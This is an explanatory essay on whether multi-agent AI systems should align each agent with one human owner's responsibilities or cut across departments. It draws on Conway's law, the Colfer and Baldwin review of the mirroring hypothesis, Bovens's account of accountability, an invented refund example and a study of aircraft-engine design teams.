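# Whether multi-agent AI systems should mirror or cut across human accountability structures

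## What it means for AI agents to mirror or cut across human responsibilities

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps and can use tools such as a search engine, a code editor or a company's payment system. Several agents that divide a task and pass work or messages to one another form a multi-agent system. Organisations that adopt these systems already divide responsibilities among departments, managers and staff, so they have to decide how the agents' work will line up with those responsibilities.

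In a mirrored design, each agent does work within a single person's area of responsibility. The person who must answer for what the agent does is its owner. An agent that only checks invoices against orders, under the head of accounts, fits this design. In a cross-cutting design, one agent works in several people's areas. For example, an agent that takes a new customer from the sales call through the contract to the first delivery cuts across sales, legal and logistics.

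With a mirrored design, people know whom to ask when something goes wrong. In a cross-cutting design, the agent follows the whole job, so less information should be lost at each handoff, the point where one agent or person passes work to another. Either design can improve the quality of the work while making it harder for a human to answer for it, or do the reverse.

### Three meanings of "mirroring"

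Writers use the word "mirroring" for three different things, which makes the literature confusing.

The oldest meaning of mirroring concerns people and technology, not AI agents. The mirroring hypothesis is the claim that organisational ties do, or should, match technical dependencies. A technical dependency exists between two tasks or components when a change in one may require a change in the other. An organisational tie is a link between people that helps them coordinate, such as regular communication or a shared employer. For example, if a change to a car's engine may force a change to its gearbox, the hypothesis predicts that the engine and gearbox teams will have an organisational tie.

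Other writers take mirroring to mean imitation, where a designer gives agents human job titles and has them work together as a company would. ChatDev, a system for writing software, has agents that play chief officers, programmers, test engineers and art designers. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) describes systems of this kind as attempts to "artificially induce Conway's Law", software engineers' name for the mirroring hypothesis. But the titles copy only the look of an organisation chart. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that an agent's role is a function that the task calls for, so the same agent can switch freely from architect to analyst. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) likewise treats a system of agents as fundamentally different from a human organisation, because agents have no bodies and none of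 the experience that shaped human social behaviour.

Finally there is the mirrored design itself, where each agent's work stays within one owner's area. What anyone calls the agent is irrelevant here.

A system can have ties that match its technical dependencies, agents that imitate human jobs, or a clear owner for each agent, without having the other two. Suppose Dana maintains a shop's checkout program and Eli its stock database, and a change in the database may require a change in the checkout. If Dana and Eli talk every day while one untitled agent edits both programs, the ties match the dependency, but the agent works in two people's areas and imitates no job. If they never talk, and the shop sets up a "chief technology officer" agent and a "tester" agent that each work on both programs, the agents imitate jobs, but neither has a clear owner and no tie covers the dependency. If they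 never talk but each has an untitled agent that works only on that person's program, every agent has a clear owner, but none imitates a job and no tie covers the dependency.

Evidence about one form of mirroring does not necessarily apply to another. An experiment in which agents do worse with job titles is not evidence against giving each agent a single owner. Research on human engineering teams applies to mirrored agent designs only by analogy, because the researchers measured ties between people.

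### Conway and Thompson

Melvin Conway, a computer scientist, and James D. Thompson, a scholar of organisations, arrived at the mirroring hypothesis independently, about a year apart, by reasoning in opposite directions. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, found no evidence that they knew of each other's work.

In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) considered a system made of parts, each designed by a group of people. If two parts connect, the groups that designed them must have negotiated an interface, meaning a specification of how the parts communicate. Groups whose parts do not connect had nothing to negotiate. Each link between parts therefore corresponds to a link between groups. The match need not be one to one, because a single group may design several parts. The organisation's structure then resembles the system's with those parts merged into one. Conway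 concluded that organisations are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures" they have.

Conway gave the example of a research organisation that had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. It assigned five people to the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three to the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

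The anecdote about two compilers is weak evidence, and Conway conceded in a footnote that his general argument may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. If any agreement about an interface counts as a link between groups, the conclusion follows from the definition. His earlier point about dividing work is more substantial. Someone has to divide the work among groups before anyone designs anything, and every division rules out designs that would need a conversation between people who have no channel for it. The problem is worse in large organisations, which have to restrict who talks to whom because ten people form 45 possible pairs and a hundred people form 4,950.

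Thompson argued that organisations group positions to reduce the effort of coordinating people whose tasks depend on each other. According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), which lists the claims of Thompson's 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, organisations first group positions with reciprocal interdependence, where work goes back and forth. They then group positions with sequential interdependence, where work flows one way, and finally those that are merely similar. When reciprocal dependencies extend beyond one group, a larger group encloses the smaller ones. Committees handle the sequential dependencies that still cross departments, and task forces handle the reciprocal ones. Colfer and Baldwin explain that Thompson also had a reason for the resulting hierarchy. People are more likely to clash when their work is more interdependent, and the enclosing group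 gives them a way to settle conflicts.

Conway thus argued that the organisation shapes the technology, while Thompson argued the reverse. People can change either one with some effort, though Colfer and Baldwin observe that management scholars tend to regard dependencies as facts of nature and engineers tend to regard the organisation chart as fixed. Conway's own advice is consistent with Thompson's view. He recommended organising a design effort according to the need for communication, and keeping the organisation flexible because the first design is almost never the best one and the need for communication changes with the design.

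A company that adopts agents can take either route. If each department head commissions an agent for the department, Conway's effect means the agents will mirror the departments, whether or not anyone thought this was a good way to divide the work. A company follows Thompson if it first maps how tasks depend on each other and then redraws people's responsibilities to fit.

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring by the attention it saves. A well-designed system consists of modules, which have many dependencies within them and few between them. People who work on one module can largely ignore the others, so it makes sense for them to talk mostly within their own group. It isn't clear how much of this applies to agents. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* describes fixed roles as a human limitation that designers needlessly copy onto agents, whereas *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* stresses agents'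 poor long-term memory, which is a different but serious limitation. In either case, the human who has to answer for the agents still has limited attention.

### Dependencies and ties as matrices

Colfer and Baldwin define mirroring with two matrices. Their example has three tasks, and Task 2 depends on Task 1. One matrix, the technical dependency matrix, has a row and a column for each task. Its only mark off the diagonal is an "x" in Task 2's row and Task 1's column.

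The organisational ties matrix has the same layout but shows people. Alice has Task 1, Bob has Task 2 and Carol has Task 3, so their initials run down the diagonal. If Alice and Bob share a tie, the entry "ab" goes in Bob's row and Alice's column. The mirroring hypothesis predicts that the two matrices will have entries in the same cells, which here means a tie between Alice and Bob and none for Carol.

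Colfer and Baldwin count three kinds of tie: communication, a shared workplace and a shared employer. Conversations are fleeting and hard to observe, so researchers often use a shared workplace as a proxy. A shared employer helps because colleagues are more inclined to cooperate and have managers who can settle disputes quickly.

The hypothesis can be a prediction that ties will appear where there are dependencies, or a recommendation, on the grounds that organisations whose ties match their dependencies will do better. Colfer and Baldwin found that the predicted pattern is common but not universal. This is evidence for the prediction, but it doesn't establish the recommendation, because many common practices don't help the organisations that follow them.

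In a footnote to their article, they write that tasks may go to machines, but that they would treat tending the machine as a person's task and look for ties between people. Applied to a multi-agent system, this puts the agent's owner on the diagonal of the grid and omits the agent. Two agents may exchange a thousand messages an hour even if their owners have no tie to each other. This is easy to miss because a diagram of agents and their messages looks much like a diagram of an organisation.

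Congruence turns the comparison into a number: the share of dependencies that a tie matches. *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* gives the formula, which comes from earlier work by Cataldo and colleagues. Let $D$ be the dependency matrix, with a 1 wherever one task depends on another. Let $A$ record assignments, with a 1 wherever a person has a task. Then

$$CR = A \, D \, A^{\top}$$

gives the coordination requirements, that is, which people need to coordinate because one has a task that depends on a task of the other's. Congruence is the proportion of these required links that also appear in the record of who actually communicates with whom.

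Alice, Bob and Carol have one required link, between Alice and Bob, so congruence is 1 if those two talk and 0 if they don't. If Alice also took over Task 2, the dependency would move onto the diagonal because it would fall within one person's work, and no link would be required.

Congruence would stay at 1 even if Carol, for whom the matrix definition predicts no tie, spent every morning in meetings with Alice and Bob. More seriously, the calculation can include only dependencies that somebody has listed. It omits hidden dependencies, which exist but which the people responsible for their two ends have not recognised, so a team can score 1 and still run into the kind of failure that the measure should warn about.

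### What it takes for someone to answer for a result

Congruence is about coordination. Two people can coordinate perfectly while neither has to answer to anyone for what they produce.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the definition also fits companies reasonably well. For example, the head of a payments department is an actor, and the finance director or a regulator is a forum.

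Bovens deliberately kept the definition of accountability narrow. Publishing data is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. An explanation that the actor was free to withhold is not enough either. Consequences must be possible, though they need not occur, and they can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like bad publicity. Some work on agents uses the word in a much weaker sense. In the experiments in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), "accountable" is a label on one of the agents. The label can change which AI model does the work, but it doesn't oblige any person to explain anything.

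Large organisations also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can't tell who did what, and the outcome emerges from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but it is also the most demanding because someone has to reconstruct each person's contribution.

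AI agents could make it harder or easier to work out who is responsible for an outcome. They add more participants to the work, and these act quickly. But a multi-agent system can also keep a trace, a stored record of what each agent received, did and passed on, and a good trace would be far more complete than a committee's minutes.

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply to any agent system:

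- **Explanation:** can someone explain the result to those entitled to ask?
- **Correction:** could that person have changed it?
- **Record:** does a record lead to that person?
- **Consequences:** do consequences follow for that person if the judgement is bad?

Explanation and consequences come from Bovens's definition, and the need for a record comes from the problem of many hands. Correction goes further than Bovens, who treats control and accountability as distinct. On Bovens's account, a minister can answer for officials whose decisions the minister never saw. It's still worth asking about correction, because agents make it very easy to appoint a nominal owner who has no means to intervene. Someone who formally approves two thousand agent decisions a day is on record for all of them but may have had no real chance to change any. A law that requires a responsible person doesn't by itself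 give that person the time or authority to intervene.

### A refund, divided three ways

An invented example shows how coordination and accountability can fail to match. A shop handles refunds in four steps, each under a different department head. Intake records the customer's claim and contact details, eligibility checks the claim against the returns policy, payment sends the money, and notice writes to the customer. Eligibility depends on intake, and payment depends on eligibility. Notice depends on payment for the amount and on intake for the address. The heads of notice and intake have no tie, but the heads involved in each of the other three dependencies talk regularly.

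| Row depends on column | Intake | Eligibility | Payment | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intake** | – | | | |
| **Eligibility** | dependency, tie | – | | |
| **Payment** | | dependency, tie | – | |
| **Notice** | dependency, **no tie** | | dependency, tie | – |

Ties match three of the four dependencies, so congruence is 3/4.

Suppose first that the shop sets up one agent per department. Each agent has one owner, so the design is mirrored, and all four dependencies cross between agents. Then the head of intake adds a box for a new email address to the claim form. The notice agent still reads the old address. Some customers never hear that their money has arrived, and they complain.

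Each part of the refund has someone accountable for it, but the shop has very little accountability for the refund as a whole. The records are excellent, since each agent's trace leads to one department head. Explaining the missing emails is harder, because the head of intake can explain only the new box and the head of notice can explain only where the notice agent looked. Either could have prevented the problem with a small change, had they known about it. A director who judges each head on their own department may well find nothing wrong in either, so neither faces consequences.

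A simple rule that both heads must approve changes to the form would create the missing tie and raise congruence to 4/4 without changing the agents. But to see the need for the rule, somebody has to know that notice depends on intake. If the heads had listed only the three dependencies they already talk about, they would have calculated 3/3 and seen no reason for a rule.

Suppose instead that one agent handles each refund from claim to email, so no dependency crosses between agents. The agent that recorded the new address also writes the email, which makes this mistake much less likely, though an outdated instruction could still cause it. Congruence among the heads is still 3/4, because they still set the rules for their own steps and the same two still don't talk to each other. Any gain comes from the agent seeing the whole case rather than from better coordination among the people.

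Accountability gets worse when a single agent follows instructions from several departments. Suppose the agent refunds a purchase outside the returns period after the customer describes a family emergency. The head of intake had told the agent to take hardship seriously, the head of eligibility had set the period, and the head of payment had allowed refunds of that size. The agent's actions fall in four people's areas, and each head can explain one set of instructions, but nobody can explain how they combined. Even a complete trace of the agent's steps might not identify who is responsible. The shop could fall back on the strategies that Bovens describes and let the chief executive answer for everything, which may satisfy outsiders without settling who should fix the instructions. The shop also loses separation of duties, the rule that no single person or agent may both approve and carry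 out the same action. The departments had kept deciding that money was due separate from sending it, and the single agent now does both.

The shop could also keep the single agent and name a refunds manager who owns the whole process, from claim to email. The agent does the same four kinds of work as before, but the design is now mirrored because all of that work falls within one person's area. Whether an agent cuts across responsibilities therefore depends on how the company divides them, which it can change. In the matrix, all four dependencies move onto the diagonal. Congruence is then undefined because there are no dependencies between people.

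The manager can explain a refund, the record identifies the manager as responsible, and the company can impose consequences. Whether the manager can also correct a problem depends on how much authority the job carries. If the head of eligibility still sets the returns period and the head of payment still sets the limits, the manager will answer for rules that other people wrote. If the manager controls those rules, the answer to all four questions is yes.

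Even then, the arrangement has drawbacks. The manager needs a working knowledge of four fields, and if the shop wants to restore separation of duties, someone outside the process has to approve at least the larger payments. Moving the boundaries between jobs also creates new dependencies. If the claim form is used for exchanges and repairs as well as refunds, whoever runs those now depends on the refunds manager's decisions about the form and has to coordinate with them, which wasn't necessary before.

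## The review of 142 studies of firms and open projects

Colfer and Baldwin gathered 142 studies that examined both the technical dependencies and the ties between people in real organisations. Such studies can provide evidence, which an invented shop can't, on whether organisations do better when the two match. The studies concern engineers, suppliers and volunteers rather than AI agents. But many describe an organisation that divided its work along the dependencies it knew about and then ran into one it had missed. This can just as easily happen to a company that divides work among agents.

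### How Colfer and Baldwin chose and coded the studies

In 2009 Colfer and Baldwin searched 19 journals, mostly in management and engineering. They also searched an index of computing research for work on open collaborative projects, where people who need not have the same employer build something together and share the results freely. They excluded pure theory, experiments, simulations and any study without enough data to compare dependencies with ties. After following up references, they had 103 studies, and a second round in 2015 added 39.

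The sample leans heavily towards engineering. Software accounts for 39 studies, including 19 on open-source projects, and the car industry accounts for 19. Banking has two, healthcare one and professional services one. Office work such as handling refunds or contracts hardly appears, although it is an obvious place to use agents.

Colfer and Baldwin first grouped all the studies together, but their 2015 update separated descriptive studies of whether ties appear where there are dependencies from normative studies of how well organisations perform when they mirror or don't. Mirroring could be common without being the best structure, because it can arise without anyone choosing it. People who run into a problem talk to whoever can help, and if the problem keeps coming back, they keep talking.

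The review covered 68 descriptive studies and 74 normative ones. Colfer and Baldwin sorted the descriptive studies by whether they found strong, partial or no mirroring. They sorted the normative ones by whether the organisation was mirrored, partially mirrored or unmirrored, and by whether it did well or poorly. They acknowledge that this sorting was subjective and coarser than the studies themselves. The counts also give each study the same weight, however large or careful it was, and don't measure how much mirroring helped.

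### Mirroring is common, but the evidence that it pays is weaker

Of the 50 descriptive studies of firms, 35 found mirroring, 11 found partial mirroring and 4 found none. Mirroring was most common in studies of whole industries (7 of 7), of communication within a firm (12 of 16) and of relations between buyers and suppliers (13 of 17). It was much less common in the six studies of what firms know. Four of them found only partial mirroring, mostly because firms had invested in knowledge of technologies outside their own tasks.

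The normative studies of firms came out as follows.

| | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirrored** | 21 | 6 |
| **Partially mirrored** | 20 | 0 |
| **Unmirrored** | 13 | 10 |

Colfer and Baldwin give the total as 64, but the numbers add up to 70. This matches the 74 normative studies minus the four on open projects. The published total probably leaves out the mirrored organisations that did poorly, since there were six of them. The error makes their percentages slightly too high but doesn't change the pattern.

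Of the mirrored organisations, 78% did well, compared with 57% of the unmirrored ones, but with only 50 cases between them, chance could easily produce a gap this size. The cases also aren't a random sample. Colfer and Baldwin point out that management researchers often look for good practice and therefore study successful firms, and successes outnumber failures in the table by 54 to 16. The perfect record of partial mirroring is suspect because firms may well have tried it and failed without any researcher writing about them.

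"Did well" here means performance, such as a product that works or a firm that keeps its market. Colfer and Baldwin did not code whether anyone could explain a failure or faced consequences for it. The nearest thing to accountability in their scheme is a shared employer, which they treat only as an aid to coordination.

### Premature modularisation

All ten unmirrored organisations that did poorly had made the same mistake, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularisation. The firm believes its product consists of separate modules, so it gives them to separate teams or suppliers with few ties between them. But the modules have hidden dependencies, which people deal with one at a time as they surface, and performance suffers.

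During the 1990s and early 2000s, several carmakers, including Ford, tried to hand the design and testing of whole modules to their suppliers, hoping for cheaper labour and faster innovation. Drawing on research by the management scholar John Paul MacDuffie, Colfer and Baldwin report that Ford moved quickly and failed, whereas Hyundai moved more slowly and, as of 2016, appeared to be succeeding.

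The slow part is finding the dependencies. Engineers have to map which parts affect which others and work out why. Then they either redesign the parts to remove a dependency or write a rule that covers it. The groups can safely ignore each other's work only after these steps, even if a manager has already declared the car modular.

Colfer and Baldwin count the ten failures as evidence for the mirroring hypothesis, because the firms' ties didn't match the true dependencies. This is reasonable as a test of the theory, but it relies on hindsight. The firms had set out to build modular organisations for what they took to be modular products, so at the time they would have thought they were mirroring. Classifying the ten cases by what the firms intended moves them to the row for mirrored organisations, which then has 21 that did well and 16 that did poorly.

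The second count is more relevant to a manager dividing up work, because the manager can match ties only to dependencies that people know about. A company that gives each department its own agent is in Ford's position if nobody has checked how the departments' tasks affect each other.

### The mirroring trap

An organisation can also suffer because it matches its current product very well. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found this in 1990 among makers of photolithographic equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The established firms were well organised for the machines they already made, but they struggled with architectural innovation, which changes how a product's components fit together and can leave the components themselves much the same. According to Colfer and Baldwin, they lacked the capabilities to adopt such innovations, or even to see their advantages.

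Henderson and Clark argue that a firm's knowledge and its ways of handling information come to follow the structure of its product. Engineers learn whose work affects theirs and stop paying attention to the rest. This is efficient until a new design connects two parts that used to be independent. The people responsible for those parts are not used to talking to each other, and news of the connection may not reach anyone who would recognise its importance.

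Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap, and it accounts for five of the six mirrored organisations that did poorly. Another case is the US construction industry, where specialist firms each handle their own part of a building. This division of work matches current building practice, but the industry struggles to adopt innovations that several firms must make together.

Colfer and Baldwin recommend partial mirroring, mainly where technology changes quickly. The firm still divides tasks along module lines, but it pays some people to understand more than their own tasks require. Those people may notice a hidden dependency before it causes a failure, or see that a rival's new design has changed which parts affect each other. Where technology is stable, Colfer and Baldwin think strict mirroring is usually good enough and cheaper.

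Partial mirroring also looks promising for accountability, because every task can keep a single owner while someone else watches the connections between tasks. But the studies didn't test this, and knowing about a connection doesn't give someone authority over it. If a member of the shop's staff knew that the notice agent relied on the intake form, they could warn both department heads about a change to the form. They might still have no power to stop the change, and nobody would hold them accountable for the missing emails.

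### Relational contracts and other ways to break the mirror

Nine of the thirteen unmirrored organisations that did well relied on relational contracts, which are working relationships that hold because both sides want them to continue, rather than because a court could enforce every term. These contracts let separate firms work on parts that depend heavily on each other, where the mirroring hypothesis predicts a single firm.

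Each partner needs to believe that the other will act in good faith and to understand what the other expects. Good faith is easier to believe in if the firms share a goal that neither could reach alone, have dealt with each other before, or have invested in things that would be worthless if the relationship ended. Apple's contract with SCI, a manufacturer, committed the two firms to assess together whether each other's innovations were feasible. The enforceable part was Apple's promise to buy parts from SCI for three years. Other sections were unenforceable, and the legal scholars who studied the contract argue that those sections were meant to let each firm learn how well the other cooperated and settled disputes.

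Chrysler's wipers for the Jeep Cherokee illustrate the problem of understanding. Chrysler outsourced the design with explicit specifications of how the wipers had to connect to the car, but the supplier misunderstood some of them. The design failed, and the two firms had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and telephoned each other daily, and the design worked. Two owners of AI agents could have a similar misunderstanding if they agree on a message format for their agents but interpret a field such as "customer address" differently.

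These cases may not break the mirror at all. Communication is one of the three kinds of tie in Colfer and Baldwin's definition, and engineers who telephone each other every day clearly have it, even if they work for different firms. The cases are good evidence that dependencies can cross a company's boundary, but much weaker evidence that people can manage those dependencies without talking.

Relational contracts also make accountability less formal. A firm that lets its partner down can lose the relationship, which is a consequence in Bovens's sense. But a driver whose wipers fail may find it hard to tell whether the carmaker or the supplier made the mistake, because the two firms designed the part together.

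In the other four unmirrored successes, a close-knit group inside one firm built a modular product. At Black and Decker, staff from several functions worked together intensively on a set of standard components, from which the company could make a wide range of power tools. Colfer and Baldwin agree with Conway that close-knit groups usually build products with interdependent parts, because colleagues who talk freely have little reason to keep their parts separate. These groups built modular products because their managers made modularity a top priority.

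### Open projects that coordinate through the work itself

Mirroring was least common in open collaborative projects. Of the 18 descriptive studies, 5 found mirroring, 3 found partial mirroring and 10 found none. Colfer and Baldwin label one of those ten as flawed. Of the other nine, five describe short-lived groups whose members work closely together in bursts, and four describe core developers who contribute to many modules. All four normative studies of open projects favoured mirroring, but four studies are too few to be conclusive.

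In some programming contests, competitors can read, copy and change each other's code. Ned Gulley, who observed several of these contests, reported that contestants rapidly revised one another's work until the winning entry was the "tangled effort of dozens of people". These rivals did not need to negotiate over who would do what.

Colfer and Baldwin explain cases like this partly by stigmergy, a form of coordination found in social insects. Each participant looks at the current state of the shared work, changes it and sees what happens, and the next participant responds to the changed work rather than to a message. In a 2010 version of the review, they called the property that makes this possible "actionable transparency". People must be able to understand the work by looking at it and be able to change it. It also helps if they can easily restore an earlier version when a change does damage.

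Stigmergy works only when people can choose their best course of action without exchanging information. Small repairs to separate parts of a program meet this condition, but a redesign of its central part usually doesn't. Open projects therefore tend to have a small core of contributors who work across the whole program and talk to each other often. The short-lived groups also communicate intensely while they last. Colfer and Baldwin conclude that these groups show how easily people can now form temporary ties, more than they contradict the hypothesis.

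AI agents that edit a shared set of files could coordinate in a similar way, and this is probably the review's closest parallel to agents. A history of every change is an excellent record of who did what, but it is much less useful for explaining why the finished program behaves as it does when dozens of contributors have rewritten each other's code. Volunteers can also walk away from a project that goes wrong, whereas a shop still owes its customer a refund.

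### When mirroring holds

*Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* (Cabigiosu and Camuffo, 2012) tested some of the conditions directly, using data from three air conditioner manufacturers on 100 components and the supply relationship behind each. When a component's design was stable, the firms shared less information with its supplier if the component was loosely connected to the rest of the product, as the mirroring hypothesis predicts.

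How well a supply relationship worked, however, depended on how much information the buyer and supplier shared, not on how modular the component was. Sharing information made less difference for more modular components, perhaps because their design had already reduced the need to coordinate. A firm with a stable, modular component can therefore talk to its supplier less and lose little, but modularity alone won't improve the relationship. The study covered only three firms in one industry, and it doesn't independently confirm Colfer and Baldwin's findings because their review included it.

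Furlan and colleagues returned to the air-conditioning industry in 2014. *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Product Modularity and Organizational Modularity* (Sorkun, 2016) reports their finding that buyers and suppliers shared little information about modular components whose technology changed slowly. When the technology changed quickly, the firms had to share information even about modular components.

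Sorkun's thesis also contains a rival review, written with Andrea Furlan, that seems to contradict Colfer and Baldwin. Of its 83 papers, only 26 supported the mirroring hypothesis and 57 criticised it. Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as criticism. Sorkun and Furlan counted a paper as critical even if it accepted that mirroring occurs under certain conditions, while Colfer and Baldwin might well have coded the same finding as partial mirroring. The rival review also covers only the effect of products on organisations, not the reverse effect that interested Conway. Sorkun and Furlan even list the research on Chrysler's wipers as support for the hypothesis, while Colfer and Baldwin use it for the opposite purpose, to show how firms work together across their boundaries.

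Sorkun and Furlan checked whether the critical papers had studied different industries or used different measures, and found no significant differences. With only 26 papers in the smaller group, they could have missed moderate ones. They then grouped the criticisms by which papers cited each other and arrived at six conditions that weaken mirroring:

- component technologies that change quickly or differ widely
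- a new product architecture
- a complex product architecture
- expertise scattered among many suppliers
- rivalry between firms
- high logistics costs

Only 49 of the 90 criticisms had a citation link to another, so the list is a better guide to what researchers discuss together than to what matters most. Logistics costs have little to do with software agents, but the first three conditions seem relevant because each makes it more likely that whoever divides the work will miss a dependency.

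Later work has mostly added further conditions. Leo (2019), in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, argued that standard interfaces are not enough and that a firm also needs to know how its components interact. Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, surveyed 173 firms that build computer systems on the same industry-standard design. Firms were less likely to use ready-made components if their customers demanded high performance or would lose a lot of money when a system failed. Leo interprets this as less mirroring, because the standard design would have let these firms buy parts from unconnected suppliers. The measure is indirect, since a firm's decision to make a part doesn't show which of its engineers talk to each other. Leo's reasoning about failures is still plausible, because serious faults often come from unintended interactions between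 components, which no single team can find alone. If this holds for agents, a company might reasonably keep the owners of a payments system in closer contact than the owners of an identical system that schedules meetings.

Electric cars provided a test in a changing industry. Their design is more modular than that of petrol cars, so full mirroring would change both factories and supply chains. *Mirroring in production?* (Alochet, Macduffie and Midler, 2023) found little sign of either change at 19 carmakers. Established firms built electric cars in the same plants as their other models, and new firms used essentially the same production process. Carmakers also made the key electric systems themselves or with allies instead of outsourcing them. The hypothesis may be wrong about electric cars, or it may have been too early to tell.

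*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), a large study that followed software projects over time, suggests that projects that follow Conway's law may not turn out detectably different from those that don't. Baldwin still defends the hypothesis in *Design rules, volume 2* (2024), but sets out "predictable exceptions" to it. If the exceptions are predictable, a manager could check for them before dividing the work.

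### Which reasons for mirroring apply to AI agents

Because Colfer and Baldwin look only at ties between people, their findings don't show how agents should communicate with each other. But several of their reasons for mirroring might also apply to agents. The main one is that mirroring saves attention. This is why they think mirroring is unnecessary for simple systems, which people can understand as a whole.

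Reducing communication is the weakest reason for mirroring. Engineers avoid unnecessary meetings because they take up the day, while agents can exchange messages quickly and cheaply. But a model can take in only so much text at once, and irrelevant material can distract it, so giving an agent a single module might help. An agent's limits needn't match a department's boundaries, though, so this is a reason to divide the work, but not to divide it by department.

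Conflicts of interest are another reason. People in different firms may hoard what they know or take advantage of what others share, and a common employer discourages this. Leitner (2023), in *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation*, examined how incentives affect the value of mirroring, using a computer simulation of departments that divide decisions among themselves. The simulated departments follow simple rules and are not AI models. Each can handle only a few decisions and has to learn which ones depend on each other. A department's reward is

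$$U = a \, c_{\text{own}} + (1 - a) \, c_{\text{others}}$$

where $c_{\text{own}}$ is the performance of its own decisions and $c_{\text{others}}$ is that of everybody else's. When $a$ is close to 1, the department cares almost only about its own results. A lower $a$ makes it more altruistic.

From time to time the departments can reallocate decisions. In some runs they seek immediate reward, and in others they try to group dependent decisions in one department, as the mirroring hypothesis recommends. Leitner found that mirroring mattered less when incentives were altruistic. This is probably because a department with a stake in everyone's results has less to gain from ignoring how its decisions affect the others.

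This suggests that a company whose agents all work towards the same goal could depart from mirroring with less loss of performance, though much would depend on the agents' instructions. If the intake agent's only target is to process claims quickly, it may pass incomplete addresses to the notice agent, much as a self-interested department would. AI agents can usually talk to each other while they work, but Leitner's departments couldn't. The simulation also measured performance rather than accountability.

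Hidden dependencies are as much a problem for agents as for people. An agent with access to several departments' systems might discover one, and it would then fill the same role as the well-informed engineer in partial mirroring. But the discovery helps with accountability only if the agent reports it to someone with the authority to act on it.

The argument from attention applies most clearly to the agents' owners. An owner has to understand an agent's work well enough to explain and correct it, and a faster agent doesn't give the owner more time to do this. Keeping each agent within one person's area limits how much that person has to understand. Owners whose agents depend on each other still need ties with each other, and these may be slow to form. Colfer and Baldwin observe that people create ties when problems force them to. If two agents resolve every mismatch between their tasks, their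 owners may never have a reason to talk until the agents meet a problem they can't solve.

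## Aircraft engines and the connections that teams missed

The review's counts suggest that partial mirroring often works, but they don't show how a team misses a dependency or how someone else catches it. Research on aircraft engines examines both more closely.

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) examines the PW4098, a large airliner engine that Pratt & Whitney developed from an earlier model. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. The company made one team responsible for each component and grouped the teams by system, so the organisation closely mirrored the engine. Six more teams had no component of their own and were responsible for making the engine work as a whole.

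### Recording interfaces and conversations separately

The researchers first asked experienced designers which components depended on which. They recorded an interface wherever one component needed another in order to work, either because the other limited its geometry or because the other passed it a force, material, energy or a signal. In the low-pressure turbine, for example, the teams have to prevent vibration from passing from the vanes to the blades. Interfaces have a direction, since one component can depend on another that doesn't depend on it.

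An interface could involve up to five types of dependency: spatial, structural, material, energy and information. Each type $d$ received a score $c_d$ from −2 to +2 for how critical it was to the component's functioning. The strength of the interface between components $i$ and $j$ was the sum of these scores, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{strength}_{ij} = \sum_{d} |c_{d,ij}|$$

The researchers called an interface strong if the total was above 4 and weak if it was lower. They found 569 interfaces, of which 250 were strong.

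They then surveyed key members of 57 of the 60 teams about their technical conversations. They counted a conversation if one team had directly asked another for technical information during detailed design and the exchange was frequent or important enough to matter. For the other three teams, they assumed that conversations went both ways. They left the six integration teams out of the comparison because those teams talked to almost everyone. The 54 component teams had 423 conversations among themselves.

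Because each team had exactly one component, the researchers could compare the two matrices cell by cell. With 54 components, each matrix has 54 × 53 = 2,862 off-diagonal cells.

| | Known interface | No known interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams talked** | 349 | 74 |
| **Teams did not talk** | 220 | 2,219 |

The matrices agree in 90% of the cells, but this overstates the match between interfaces and conversations because most cells are empty in both. Of the 569 known interfaces, 220 (39%) had no matching conversation, so congruence was only 61%. Of the 423 conversations, 74 (17%) were between teams whose components had no known interface.

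Many of the 220 silent interfaces were probably harmless. The designers had listed them all, and 150 were weak. In an online supplement, Sosa and colleagues point out that some interfaces may not have changed since the earlier engine, so teams who remembered them would have had nothing to discuss. The 74 unexpected conversations deserve at least as much attention, because some of those teams had found a dependency that was missing from the designers' list.

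### Why teams missed more across boundaries

Mismatches were much more common between groups than within them. The first row below comes from the supplement, and the second follows from the study's counts and group sizes.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Talked, given a known interface** | 81% of 231 | 48% of 338 |
| **Talked, given no known interface** | 22% of 97 | 2% of 2,196 |

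About 176 of the 220 silent interfaces therefore crossed a boundary between groups. Sosa and colleagues had expected this for two reasons. Designers tend to know one system well and may overlook how it affects the others, which leaves interfaces off the list. Groups also develop their own vocabulary and identity, which makes it harder for members to talk to outsiders, even about interfaces on the list.

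The statistical analysis complicated this account. Interfaces and conversations both cluster within groups, and once the researchers allowed for this, the link between an interface and a conversation was stronger between groups than within them. The table helps explain why. A known interface raised the chance of a conversation about fourfold within a group, from 22% to 81%, and about twentyfold between groups, from 2% to 48%. Engineers seldom talked to another group without a technical reason, but when they had one, they still didn't talk 52% of the time. A manager looking for likely trouble can therefore start with the interfaces between groups.

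Teams in the same group could also learn of changes indirectly. Many parts were supposed to keep the spatial arrangement they had in the earlier engine, but the heat and loads on them changed. Teams often heard about such changes from a third team in their group that worked with both of them. Teams in different groups had fewer chances to learn of changes this way.

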